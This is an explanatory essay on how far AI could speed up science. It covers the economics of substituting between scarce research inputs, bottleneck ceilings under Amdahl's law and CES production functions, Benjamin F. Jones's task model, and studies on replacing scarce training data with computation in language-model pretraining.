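# Replacing one scarce research input with another, and what this does to estimates of how far AI could speed up science

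## Bottlenecks in research and what it means to replace a scarce input

Scientific research draws on researchers' thinking, specialist skill, data, experiments, equipment, computing power and time. Artificial intelligence (AI) mainly makes thinking more abundant. Software can now search the literature, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and, in mathematics, prove theorems. But a telescope still has a limited number of observing nights a year, and cells in a dish grow no faster than before. How much faster does a field move when thinking becomes abundant but data, specialist skill, instruments and time stay scarce?

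In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a thought experiment from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would hold science back if machines did nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben's answer is the choice of questions, access to the physical world, the validation of claims, and institutions that can be held accountable for decisions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much a field still gains from extra thinking given such limits. Those returns depend largely on whether the extra thinking can replace what is scarce. Economists call this replacement *substitution*, which means getting the same result with less of one input by using more of another.

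### The basic terms

An *input* is anything that research depends on. For a botanist who studies drought in wheat, the inputs include seed, greenhouse space, the botanist's time and a growing season. A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage currently limits the pace of research. If the greenhouse holds forty pots and the botanist has ideas for experiments that would need four hundred, greenhouse space is the bottleneck, and another idea would barely speed up the research.

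A *production function* is a rule, usually an equation, that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For the botanist, findings per year might equal pots per year times the share of pots that yield a finding. Two recent production functions for research combine their inputs differently. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, multiply four rates: how often a team hits on a question, how often it finds an idea for answering it, how likely a test of a proposed design is to succeed, and how many tests a scientist can run. Doubling any of these rates doubles the output. Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, which people or machines perform, and combines them through an average that the weakest tasks dominate, so doubling the output of one task may add very little to the total.

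A *speed-up* is the pace of progress with AI divided by the pace without it, for a stated outcome. A botanist who publishes twice as many papers a year with AI has a speed-up of 2 in papers but perhaps only 1 in drought-resistant varieties. The number means little without a stated outcome, because people disagree even about whether research is becoming more productive. In a 2022 expert survey cited in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, 15% of respondents thought research productivity had fallen over the past decade and more than half thought it had risen. DeBardeleben notes that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every human workday. That ratio measures an input to research, so it doesn't show how much faster discoveries were made.

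Two inputs are *complements* when more of one makes the other more valuable, like a microscope and a technician who can prepare slides. They are *substitutes* when having more of one means a laboratory needs less of the other, like software that counts cells in an image and a student who counts them by eye. The same tool can substitute for one input and complement another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, replaces much of the laboratory work on structures. Yet specialist laboratories hired more biologists after it arrived, to check and interpret its predictions, according to a 2024 study by Cavalli that Agrawal and colleagues discuss.

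The *exchange rate*, which textbooks call the marginal rate of technical substitution, is how much of one input it takes to replace one unit of another at a given mix of the two. If an ecologist can drop one field visit for every three extra satellite images, the rate is three images per visit. The rate usually rises as the ecologist drops more visits, because the first ones dropped are those that images replace well.

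The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how quickly the exchange rate worsens. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in the exchange rate. Suppose the ecologist doubles the number of images per visit. If the number of images needed to replace one visit also doubles, from three to six, σ is 1. If it jumps to thirty, σ is far below 1, and visits have become much harder to replace with images. When σ stays below 1, holding one input fixed caps output, however much of the other the ecologist adds. When σ is above 1, there is no cap. Many papers describe the same property with an exponent ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means there is a cap.

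### Finding one compound in a hundred

Suppose a laboratory wants a compound that blocks a certain protein, and on average it has to test 100 compounds to find one that works. It then pays for a model that predicts which compounds will bind. The first $10,000 of modelling work cuts the average number of tests to 20, the second $10,000 cuts it to 10, and the third cuts it to 8. These figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic comes from the model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which the expected number of tests is 1 divided by the hit rate (the chance that any one test succeeds).

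| Blocks of modelling | Hit rate | Tests needed | Tests saved by the latest block | Modelling cost per test saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 80 | $125 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 2 | $5,000 |

The exchange rate gets forty times worse between the first block and the third. Some of this comes from the model improving more slowly, but most of it arises because the average number of tests needed to find a working compound is one divided by the hit rate. Raising the hit rate eightfold, from 12.5% to 100%, would save only seven more tests. The last test is always needed, because the laboratory can't know that a compound works until someone tests it.

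How far down the table the laboratory goes depends on prices. If a test costs $500, only the first block of modelling is worth buying. If AI then makes modelling a hundred times cheaper, even the third block costs only $50 per test saved, so the laboratory buys that too. The lower price makes it worthwhile to use a lot of modelling to save one test, but it does not by itself reduce the amount of modelling needed.

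The elasticity also falls. Calculated between the midpoints of the steps, σ is about 1.2 from the first block to the second and about 0.6 from the second to the third. An economist who saw only the early steps would conclude that testing puts no cap on this laboratory's output.

### Four routes around a scarce input

The most direct route is to choose experiments better. *Bayesian optimisation*, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as the most common method in automated laboratories, searches for the best result when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It updates a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the conditions after each trial, then uses the model to pick the next one. *Active learning* instead picks trials to improve the model as much as possible, which suits a scientist who wants to understand how the outcome varies across all the conditions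 as well as where it is best.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of laboratories where an algorithm selects the experiments and machines run them. The algorithms cut the number of experiments needed by a median factor of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100, but most of those comparisons are with random sampling, which is a weak baseline. In one simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10. The gap was wider in a problem with ten variables, where 50 chemists led for the first five experiments, fell behind by the fifteenth, and never found the optimum that the algorithm reached within fifty. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the improvement in results over random sampling peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines. A laboratory that will cover most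 of the search space anyway gains little from choosing the order of its experiments well.

A laboratory can also replace an expensive measurement with a cheaper prediction, called a *surrogate*. Agrawal and colleagues report that GNoME, a model for materials, screened more than two million possible crystal structures and identified 380,000 as stable, which spared researchers many costly simulations. But surrogates depend on earlier measurements. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that the data for AlphaFold took something like 100,000 PhD-years to produce. In a field without such data, someone has to make the measurements first. A surrogate also differs in kind from what it replaces. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns against treating simulations as like-for-like replacements for experiments, and points out that observational records establish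 correlations, not causes.

Buying or building more of the scarce input is a less obvious case of replacement, because the laboratory doesn't economise on anything. It uses what it has plenty of (money, or AI engineering work) to get more of what it lacks. With a second testing robot, the compound laboratory still has 100 tests to run but finishes them in half the days. In July 2026, Semafor published a forecast that humanoid robots would handle mice and slice tissue, and that laboratories would run around the clock. *Levers for Biological Progress*, published by Asimov Press, also treats faster experiments and better datasets as central to any large acceleration in biology. Such robots would help most with routine, standardised work. They cannot duplicate a unique specimen or repeat an observation that everyone missed.

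Finally, researchers can switch to a method that needs less of the scarce input. An economist who cannot run a trial may look for a natural experiment, where an accident of policy or geography led to similar people being treated differently. This takes far less fieldwork but much more thought, because the economist has to judge whether the accident was as good as random. AI researchers can similarly run many small experiments and extrapolate from them, one of several options that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists. Switching may take a long time because someone has to invent the new method first. But it can also reduce the need for the scarce input the most, since a new method for finding compounds would have a different table from the one above.

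### What substitution is not

It helps to give the compound project a calendar: 20 days of planning and analysis, 100 days of testing at one compound a day, and 30 days to confirm the hit in living cells, 150 days in all. Now let AI do the planning and analysis in no time. The project takes 130 days, a speed-up of about 1.15, and the laboratory still tests 100 compounds. This is automation of a task, and it leaves the need for every other input where it was. Jones has a good example from economics. Inverting one large regression matrix by hand would take a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. (Where researchers' hours are themselves the bottleneck, automation *is* substitution, of machine thinking for human thinking.)

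If the model also cuts the tests from 100 to 8, the project takes 38 days, and this substitution raises the speed-up to about 3.9.

Suppose next that 10 of the 30 days of confirmation are spent waiting for a committee to meet. Abolishing the wait cuts the project to 28 days without using more of any input, though the cells still take as long to grow. A funder could likewise shorten its grant process tomorrow by changing its procedures, whereas avoiding the time cells need to grow requires a different experiment. But institutions can be slow to change. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects AI in science to repeat the history of information technology, whose productivity gains came more than a decade late and required broad changes in how organisations worked.

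Replacing a scarce input can also move the bottleneck to another step. Confirmation took a fifth of the original schedule, but after the cut to 8 tests it takes 30 of the 38 days, so better prediction of compounds would now save little more time. *Scaling Science* (2026) predicts a similar shift across research generally, from producing hypotheses to evaluating them and getting physical feedback. DeBardeleben sketches a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, in which AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce them to 40, the programme pays to synthesise 6, and the instrument schedule has room for 2. The bottleneck has also moved in mathematics, where no instruments are needed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems, and the slow steps are now formalising, reviewing and absorbing the results.

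DeBardeleben accepts that AI will speed up reviewing too, since reviewing is also thinking, but sees the lasting limit as whatever inference cannot supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made. A queue of unread proofs may therefore be temporary, unlike a queue for an accelerator.

### Why estimates miss in both directions

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up is to ask what share of today's work AI could do and assume the rest stays the same. For the compound project, this gives a speed-up of 1.15 times, while the laboratory gets 3.9 times, because the method assumes the project will still need all 100 tests. Duraisamy reasons this way about commercial aviation. If AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, even a perfect system would give a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Duraisamy concedes in the post that the shares could change once AI crosses some threshold. Replacing one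 input with another changes the shares in just this way.

Elasticities that economists measure from past data tend to understate how easily one input can replace another in the long run. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2018) shows that, for capital and labour, the long-run elasticity is always higher than the short-run one when changing technology is costly. The growth economist Charles I. Jones similarly attributes measured elasticities to the short run, and long-run growth to a production function of a different shape. For example, a firm that gains a thousand workers this year may have too few machines for them, but over a decade it can build a factory designed for a larger workforce. In what it calls a rough note, Forethought argues that AI systems could reorganise their own research in days or weeks, which would make the short run very short. This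 is conjecture, and it applies best to research that doesn't require building anything.

Assuming free replacement produces a larger error. The first block of modelling saved 80 tests, so at a constant exchange rate, 1.25 blocks would eliminate all testing. The mistake is obvious from the whole table, but forecasters of very capable AI have only the equivalent of its first row or two. Forethought observes that the data behind economists' estimates often cover about a twofold change in the ratio of inputs, while the forecasts need changes of several orders of magnitude.

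The choice of what to count as the input can reverse the result. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labour, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. When the input is research computing power, the estimate implies that the two are substitutes. When the model also accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ falls to roughly zero, which means that extra researchers, human or artificial, can do almost nothing without more computing power.

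## How a fixed input limits the gain from all the others

The simplest formula for the limit that a scarce input sets comes from computer engineering. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from making one part of a program faster. If that part takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes S times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If a fraction f of a program's running time is sped up by a factor of S, that part now takes f/S of the original total time, and the rest still takes 1 − f. As S grows without limit, f/S approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches its ceiling of 1/(1 − f).

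Duraisamy, who applies the law to whole scientific fields, gives the example of an AI that does 40% of the work 90 times faster, which makes the whole about 1.65 times as fast. Making that 40% instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 1.67, and an AI just ten times faster would give 1.56. Better AI therefore soon stops mattering when f, the share of work it speeds up, is small, while for large f the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the remaining share. Duraisamy guesses that thinking and routine labour account for 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which limits the overall speedup to 10 times, but the ceiling would be 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

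In Amdahl's law, the amount of each kind of work is fixed, and so are the resources for the slow part. Economists use a more flexible formula that lets them set how easily one input can replace another.

### The ceiling in the CES function

CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let T be the amount of thinking that goes into a field and E the number of experiments, both measured so that today's amount is 1. The CES production function is then

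pace = [a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on thinking. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and thinking can replace experiments at a constant rate. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller number counts.

If E stays at 1 while T grows, whether the pace has a ceiling depends on ρ. When ρ is negative, T^ρ is 1 divided by a power of T, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With equal weights (a = 0.5), that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is positive, T^ρ grows without limit and so does the pace. In the borderline case, ρ = 0, the formula becomes T^a × E^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. It has no ceiling, but with equal weights the field needs four times as much thinking for each doubling of its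 pace.

Forethought lists the ceilings for equal weights at several values of ρ. The table adds what the formula gives for smaller increases in thinking.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 2 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
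| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | none |

Doubling the thinking raises the pace by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0. To tell these cases apart from data on a doubling, an economist would have to measure research output to within two or three per cent, which hardly anyone can do. Yet further increases in thinking can never raise the pace above 6 times its starting level at ρ = −0.4, while at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. Most estimates of σ come from small changes in the mix of inputs, which makes it hard to tell from them whether a ceiling exists.

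A ceiling can also be too high to approach in practice. At ρ = −0.1, a field would need more than 200 billion times as much thinking to get halfway to its ceiling of 1,024. For any likely increase, more thinking keeps helping, but by less and less, whether ρ is −0.1 or 0.

The weights matter as much as ρ does. In this formula, a is the percentage by which the pace rises today when thinking increases by 1%. If a field already has far more ideas than it can test, a is small. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 for a = 0.5, but only 1.7 for a = 0.1. A comment posted under Forethought's note illustrates the problem with assuming equal weights, using an imaginary AI company with today's computers and a single, slow researcher, Bob. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, unlimited thinking could speed up Bob's company about sixfold at most. Real AI companies, with their large staffs, already move much faster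 than Bob's company would even after that speed-up.

At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 1/(1 − a), the same as in Amdahl's law. Benjamin F. Jones points out that the two are connected because Amdahl's law combines the speeds of the parts through a weighted harmonic mean. A team can make up for slow experiments by thinking faster, but only until the thinking takes no time.

### Benjamin F. Jones's model

Two researchers named Jones have shaped this subject and are easy to confuse. Benjamin F. Jones, of Northwestern University, developed the 2025 model of AI in research and development (R&D) that divides research into many tasks. Charles I. Jones, of Stanford, works on long-run economic growth.

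In Benjamin F. Jones's model, the effect of AI on a field depends on three quantities:

- g, the share of research tasks that machines do
- M, how productive the machines are at those tasks
- ρ, which combines the tasks as in the CES function and is negative, so that bottlenecks exist

"Machines" here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every task, and a task goes to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar. A laboratory has a fixed budget, takes wages and equipment prices as given, and divides its money among the tasks so as to progress as fast as possible. The resulting pace is proportional to

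budget / [g·(m/M)^b + (1 − g)·(w/H)^b]^(1/b), with b = ρ/(ρ − 1)

where m is the price of machines, w is the wage, and H is how productive people are. So m/M is what a unit of machine work costs, and w/H is what a unit of human work costs.

Nobody observes M directly, but Jones shows that it can be inferred from the laboratory's accounts. If s is the share of spending that goes on machines, a 1% improvement in M raises the pace of progress by s per cent. If M grows without limit, the pace rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/b), which at ρ = −1 is 1/(1 − s)². In official statistics for the United States and other OECD countries, labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending, so Jones sets s at one-third. Unlimited productivity at every task that machines now do would then multiply the pace of progress by 2.25.

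### Why the answer is 2.25 and not 1.5

Amdahl's law with f = 1/3 gives 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the budget.

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on researchers, and completes one project in twelve months. Machine work takes four months and human work takes eight. (The shares of time and money match because, at ρ = −1, a laboratory that divides its budget optimally spends on each task in proportion to the time it takes.) If the machine work became instantaneous and free, the project would still take eight months, so the laboratory would work 12/8 = 1.5 times as fast.

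But the laboratory still has the $1 million it used to spend on machines, and it uses this money to hire 50% more researchers. The larger team finishes the human work in 5⅓ months instead of eight, so the speed-up is 12 divided by 5⅓, or 2.25.

The gain splits into the same two factors at any negative ρ. With the old division of spending, the pace rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ), the CES ceiling from before. Moving the freed money to the remaining tasks multiplies this by 1/(1 − s). At ρ = −0.5, the first factor is 2.25 and the second is still 1.5, so the ceiling with the money moved is about 3.4.

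The budget therefore allows another kind of substitution, because money saved on machine work can be used to hire more researchers, even if machines can't do the researchers' tasks. How well this works depends on whether money can buy the scarce input. Jones takes wages as given because R&D is only about 3% of the economy, and that seems reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory in a small field saved money on machines at the same time, they would all bid for the same specialists. Wages would rise, and if the number of specialists couldn't grow, the speed-up would fall back to 1.5. It would also fall back to 1.5 if the human work consisted of steps that one person must carry out in order, because the extra researchers would have nothing to do.

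The figure of 2.25 is also too high for AI alone, since it assumes that telescopes, buildings and electricity become infinitely productive too. Jones therefore calculates a second case, in which AI does half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are. Tasks that made up one-sixth of the original spending then become free. With five-sixths remaining, the time saved gives a factor of 1.2 and the money saved gives another 1.2, which multiply to 1.44.

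### When AI also takes over human tasks

The calculations so far assume that machines only get better at the tasks they already do. The ceiling rises much more when AI takes over work that people do now. If people keep a fraction h of their present tasks, and machines become infinitely productive at all the others, the pace at ρ = −1 rises by a factor of 1/(h × ⅔)². The table compares this factor with the one from Amdahl's law and with the one for machines that become 100 times as productive. The last column assumes that machines start out doing half of all tasks, as in Jones's examples.

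| Human tasks that AI takes over | Amdahl's law | Unlimited machine productivity | Machines 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 | 59 |

The budget matters far more here. When AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the tasks left to people used to absorb one-fifteenth of the budget. They now receive all of it, so the factor of 15 from Amdahl's law becomes 15 × 15 = 225. Most of the extra money was already paying researchers, who now move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Jones assumes, for simplicity, that people are equally productive at every task. In a real field, people who used to write analysis code would have to become as good at surgery on mice as those who had always done it. If they fall short, the gain lies between 15 and 225.

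The other strong assumption, as before, is that every machine improves. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, but half of the existing machine work stays as slow and expensive as it is today. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling drops from 225 to about 18, because the equipment then limits the pace instead of people.

The gain from making machines better also depends on how many tasks they do, and vice versa. The pace of research can rise without limit only if machines both take over every task and keep improving. If machines do half the tasks on a third of the budget, extending them to every remaining task without making them any better multiplies the pace by 2.25, the same gain as making them infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If machines are only just worth using, full automation brings no gain, because each newly automated task costs as much as it did before.

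Jones finds that, at ρ = −1 in the model, research cannot speed up tenfold until AI can do slightly more than half of today's human research tasks. If AI can do 60% of them, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive for a tenfold speedup, and if it can do 80%, about ten times. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold gain in any field where people must still do most of their current work. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, Jones expects the gain could be enormous.

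These are all initial speedups. If a field gets harder as it advances, some of the gain fades. Jones cites evidence that this is so for economic growth and for Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. A field can also speed up without the economy doing so. If the economy depends on its slowest sectors, they limit its overall gain, just as a scarce input limits the gain within a field. As a rough illustration, if half of all fields went 225 times as fast and the other half 1.44 times as fast, the harmonic mean would be about 2.9.

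### How strong the evidence for bottlenecks is

Nearly all of these figures use ρ = −1. Benjamin F. Jones takes this value mainly from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They fitted a production function of the same form separately to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. ρ was negative in every field, and its median was about −1.

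The inputs that varied in that study were people. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and holds that the same analytic principles apply to machines. They may, but there are two reasons for caution. First, researchers differ from one another far less than a fast computer differs from a person with pencil and paper, so applying a value estimated from teams to machines requires a large extrapolation. Second, a low ρ between colleagues means that a strong team member cannot make up for a weak one while both keep their tasks, but an AI system might take over the weak member's task altogether. In Jones's model that is a change in g, and an estimate of ρ can't be used to predict how far g could rise. Jones proposes using AI benchmarks to measure all three quantities in each field.

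In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin F. Jones (2026) also argues from history, noting that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while average productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. This is weaker evidence for strong bottlenecks than it seems. Suppose computing had a constant 3% share of the economy. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, an improvement of 10^17 would raise total output only by a factor of 10^17 to the power 0.03, which is about 3.2. Computers would then have to account for all the productivity growth of the period, which is hard to believe, so some bottleneck probably exists. But the comparison cannot show whether ρ is closer to −1 or to −0.2.

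The examples from research itself are more to the point. Jones returns to the statistical software that has not transformed economics, but admits that it's hard to know how to measure progress there. Telescopes improved human sight almost beyond comparison, and cosmologists are still struggling with dark matter. In particle physics, as the economist Bronwyn Hall observes in a discussion that Jones cites, computers transformed several central tasks while people went on doing a large share of the rest. One reason may be that new instruments create new work for people. (Some of the slowness may have a different cause, however. If each discovery is harder than the last, better tools could have made a great difference and still left the pace looking much the same.)

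All of these tools were narrow. Charles I. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide which matrix a computer should invert and which hypothesis to test. Deciding what to test is also thinking, and an AI system might learn to do it. The history is therefore good evidence that even unlimited speedups of a few tasks achieve little, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could spread to most of the thinking in a field.

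Benjamin F. Jones also argues from examples of failure. A rocket with a thousand parts and no engine does not fly, and an AI system that gets 98% of the steps right can still ruin a project with the other 2%. These examples show that the parts are essential, which is true whenever ρ is zero or below. They rule out easy replacement but leave open whether there is a ceiling on the rate of progress, which requires ρ to be strictly negative. At ρ = 0, a field with no experiments makes no progress, but a field with a small, fixed number of experiments can progress at any speed, given enough thinking.

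### Why the ceiling may rise over time

Charles I. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, started from a conflict between long-run data and most estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour, which are below 1. Equipment has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades. If σ were permanently below 1, capital owners' share of income should have dwindled as machines became abundant, but in the United States it was 30.9% in 1960 and 33.6% in 1996. Growth in income per person has also shown no trend for more than a century, and in standard growth theory, steady growth with ever-cheaper equipment requires σ to be exactly 1.

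Jones's solution is to distinguish the short run from the long run. He treats a production technique as an idea that suits a particular mix of inputs. In the short run, σ is a property of a single technique, but in the long run it depends on how easily people can find other techniques that suit a new mix.

A research example shows how this can remove a ceiling. Suppose a field can run 100 experiments a year, and its current method needs ten experiments and one year of a researcher's thinking per finding. Ten researchers then produce ten findings a year, and an eleventh adds nothing, so σ is zero. If somebody invents a method that needs five experiments and two years of thinking per finding, 40 researchers can produce 20 findings a year. A third method, which needs two and a half experiments and four years of thinking per finding, lets 160 researchers produce 40. Extra thinking adds nothing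 while the method stays the same, but each move to the next method lets a fourfold increase in thinking double the output. This is the Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, the row of the CES table that has no ceiling.

It works only as long as new methods keep coming at the same rate of exchange. Jones concedes that a long-run σ of exactly 1 is "somewhat arbitrary" unless something explains it, and offers an explanation based on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If it follows a Pareto distribution, a technique that beats the current standard has the same chance of being at least twice as good, however high that standard is. Inventors therefore never run out of large improvements, and σ equals 1.

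This assumption is doubtful for laboratory science. If every finding needs at least one experiment to confirm it, 100 experiments a year can never yield more than 100 findings, whatever methods people invent. The field in the example could still go ten times as fast as now before reaching that limit. So new techniques may raise the ceiling a long way without removing it, and how far they can raise it depends on the least amount of the scarce input that any method could need. Jones's evidence comes from factories and whole economies and contains no information about that minimum.

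Charles I. Jones has since moved to a model with tasks, which brings him closer to Benjamin F. Jones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles I. Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as weak links, with σ between them well below 1, so infinite output at some tasks still leaves total output finite. But they point out that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms also hand more tasks over to machines when machines become cheaper.

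They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The exact percentage deserves little trust, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks had been automated and when, a step they themselves call heroic. But any figure near it would still mean that most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks, and much less from making them better at old ones.

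Automation has been slow. Jones and Tonetti project it forward in a model where automation also speeds up the search for new ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, because machines must first take over the last tasks that people do.

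## Replacing scarce data with computation

Suppose that, in the formulas for a fixed input, data stays fixed while computing power grows. The ceiling then depends on how much a computer can learn from existing observations. Developers of language models have measured this most carefully, because they can hold the data fixed, vary the computing power and repeat the experiment. They also have a practical reason to measure it, because the computing power used for training is growing much faster than the supply of web text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in training computation at about fourfold a year and the growth in web text at 3% a year.

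### Getting more out of the same text

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers show the model each passage once when they have plenty of text, but when they run short, the easiest remedy is to show it the same text again. Each complete pass through the text is called an *epoch*.

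Muennighoff and colleagues published the best-known measurements of training on repeated text in 2023. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four epochs were almost as good as fresh text, but the gains shrank quickly after that. Their formula still gave every further pass some positive value, but in practice a model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called *overfitting*.

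Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, asked how good a model they could train with 200 million tokens and no limit on computing. (The largest models train on trillions of tokens.) They started with the standard recipe of more passes over the data and larger models, and found that both eventually raise the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did worse than one with 600 million.

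Two changes helped. One was much stronger *regularisation*, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models consistently did better than smaller ones. The other was an *ensemble*, a set of models trained from different random starting points whose predictions are averaged. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different patterns in the text, and averaging combines them.

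Kim and colleagues measured how much data computation could replace by calculating how much more text the standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. It would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match their best single model and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gives a ceiling of 5.17 times as much text.

The price in computing was enormous. A common rule for a single pass is one parameter for every 20 tokens, or a model of 10 million parameters for 200 million tokens. Five models, each 140 times that size and each reading the text about 16 times, need roughly 11,000 times as much computing. (Measured against that single pass, the saving in text would be larger than 3.75, because the standard recipe already repeats the text.)

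Later work has improved the rate. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Training eight independent models for 32 epochs each was worth about 10 times the text, but this figure isn't comparable with Stanford's because the baselines differ. Their own method saves many models along a few training runs and trains each one partly on the predictions of the one before. It matched the eight models with about 56 epochs in total instead of 256, a 4.6-fold reduction. At 256 epochs it was worth about 12 times the text. Nearly quadrupling the epochs to 960 raised that by only about 7%, to 12.9 times.

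According to Mandal and colleagues, a model can learn even from a predecessor trained on exactly the same text because the predecessor supplies a probability for every word that might come next, while the text shows only the word that did. Those probabilities carry information about which words resemble each other. This information was already in the text, but the probabilities make it easier to learn.

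Some apparent limits on replacing data with computation come from a particular training method. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that earlier formulas for data-limited training predict that loss rises beyond about 10^18 to 10^19 operations, meaning that more computation makes the model worse. When they adjusted the training settings to the size of each run and added ensembles, the loss was still falling at 10^20 operations. Charles I. Jones describes a similar process at the scale of whole economies, in which people find new techniques that suit the new mix of inputs.

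For a single model and a given technique, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, have put the ceiling into a formula. If a model reads a text once and then k more times, the repeats are worth

R* × (1 − e^(−k/R*))

fresh copies of the text. However large k gets, the total never exceeds R*. They trained models with between 14 million and 600 million parameters and found that R* falls as models get larger, and also as the amount of text per parameter rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values give an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. For the larger model, the first repeat is worth 0.88 of a fresh copy, the fifth 0.33 and the tenth 0.09. At 7 billion parameters R* would be about 1.5, but that is more than ten times the size of anything they trained.

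This fits badly with the extrapolation by Kim and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the saving in data will stay roughly constant at any scale. The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues let the size and number of models grow without limit, whereas Qin and colleagues keep one model of a given size. The second case seems closer to the situation of a developer who has to run the finished model at a reasonable cost, although Kim and colleagues compressed an ensemble of eight models into a single small model that kept 83% of the gain. Nobody has publicly tested either extrapolation at anything near the scale of the largest models.

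In the closest thing to a practical test, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models answered 40.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from better settings, which raised a single model's score on the small dataset from 30.6% to 35.8%.

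### Text and proofs that machines write

A computer can also write new training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each document in a collection of 200 million tokens up to 32 times. Training on the mixture of original and rewritten text worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much original text, and the gain levelled off at about 32 versions. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each passage leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

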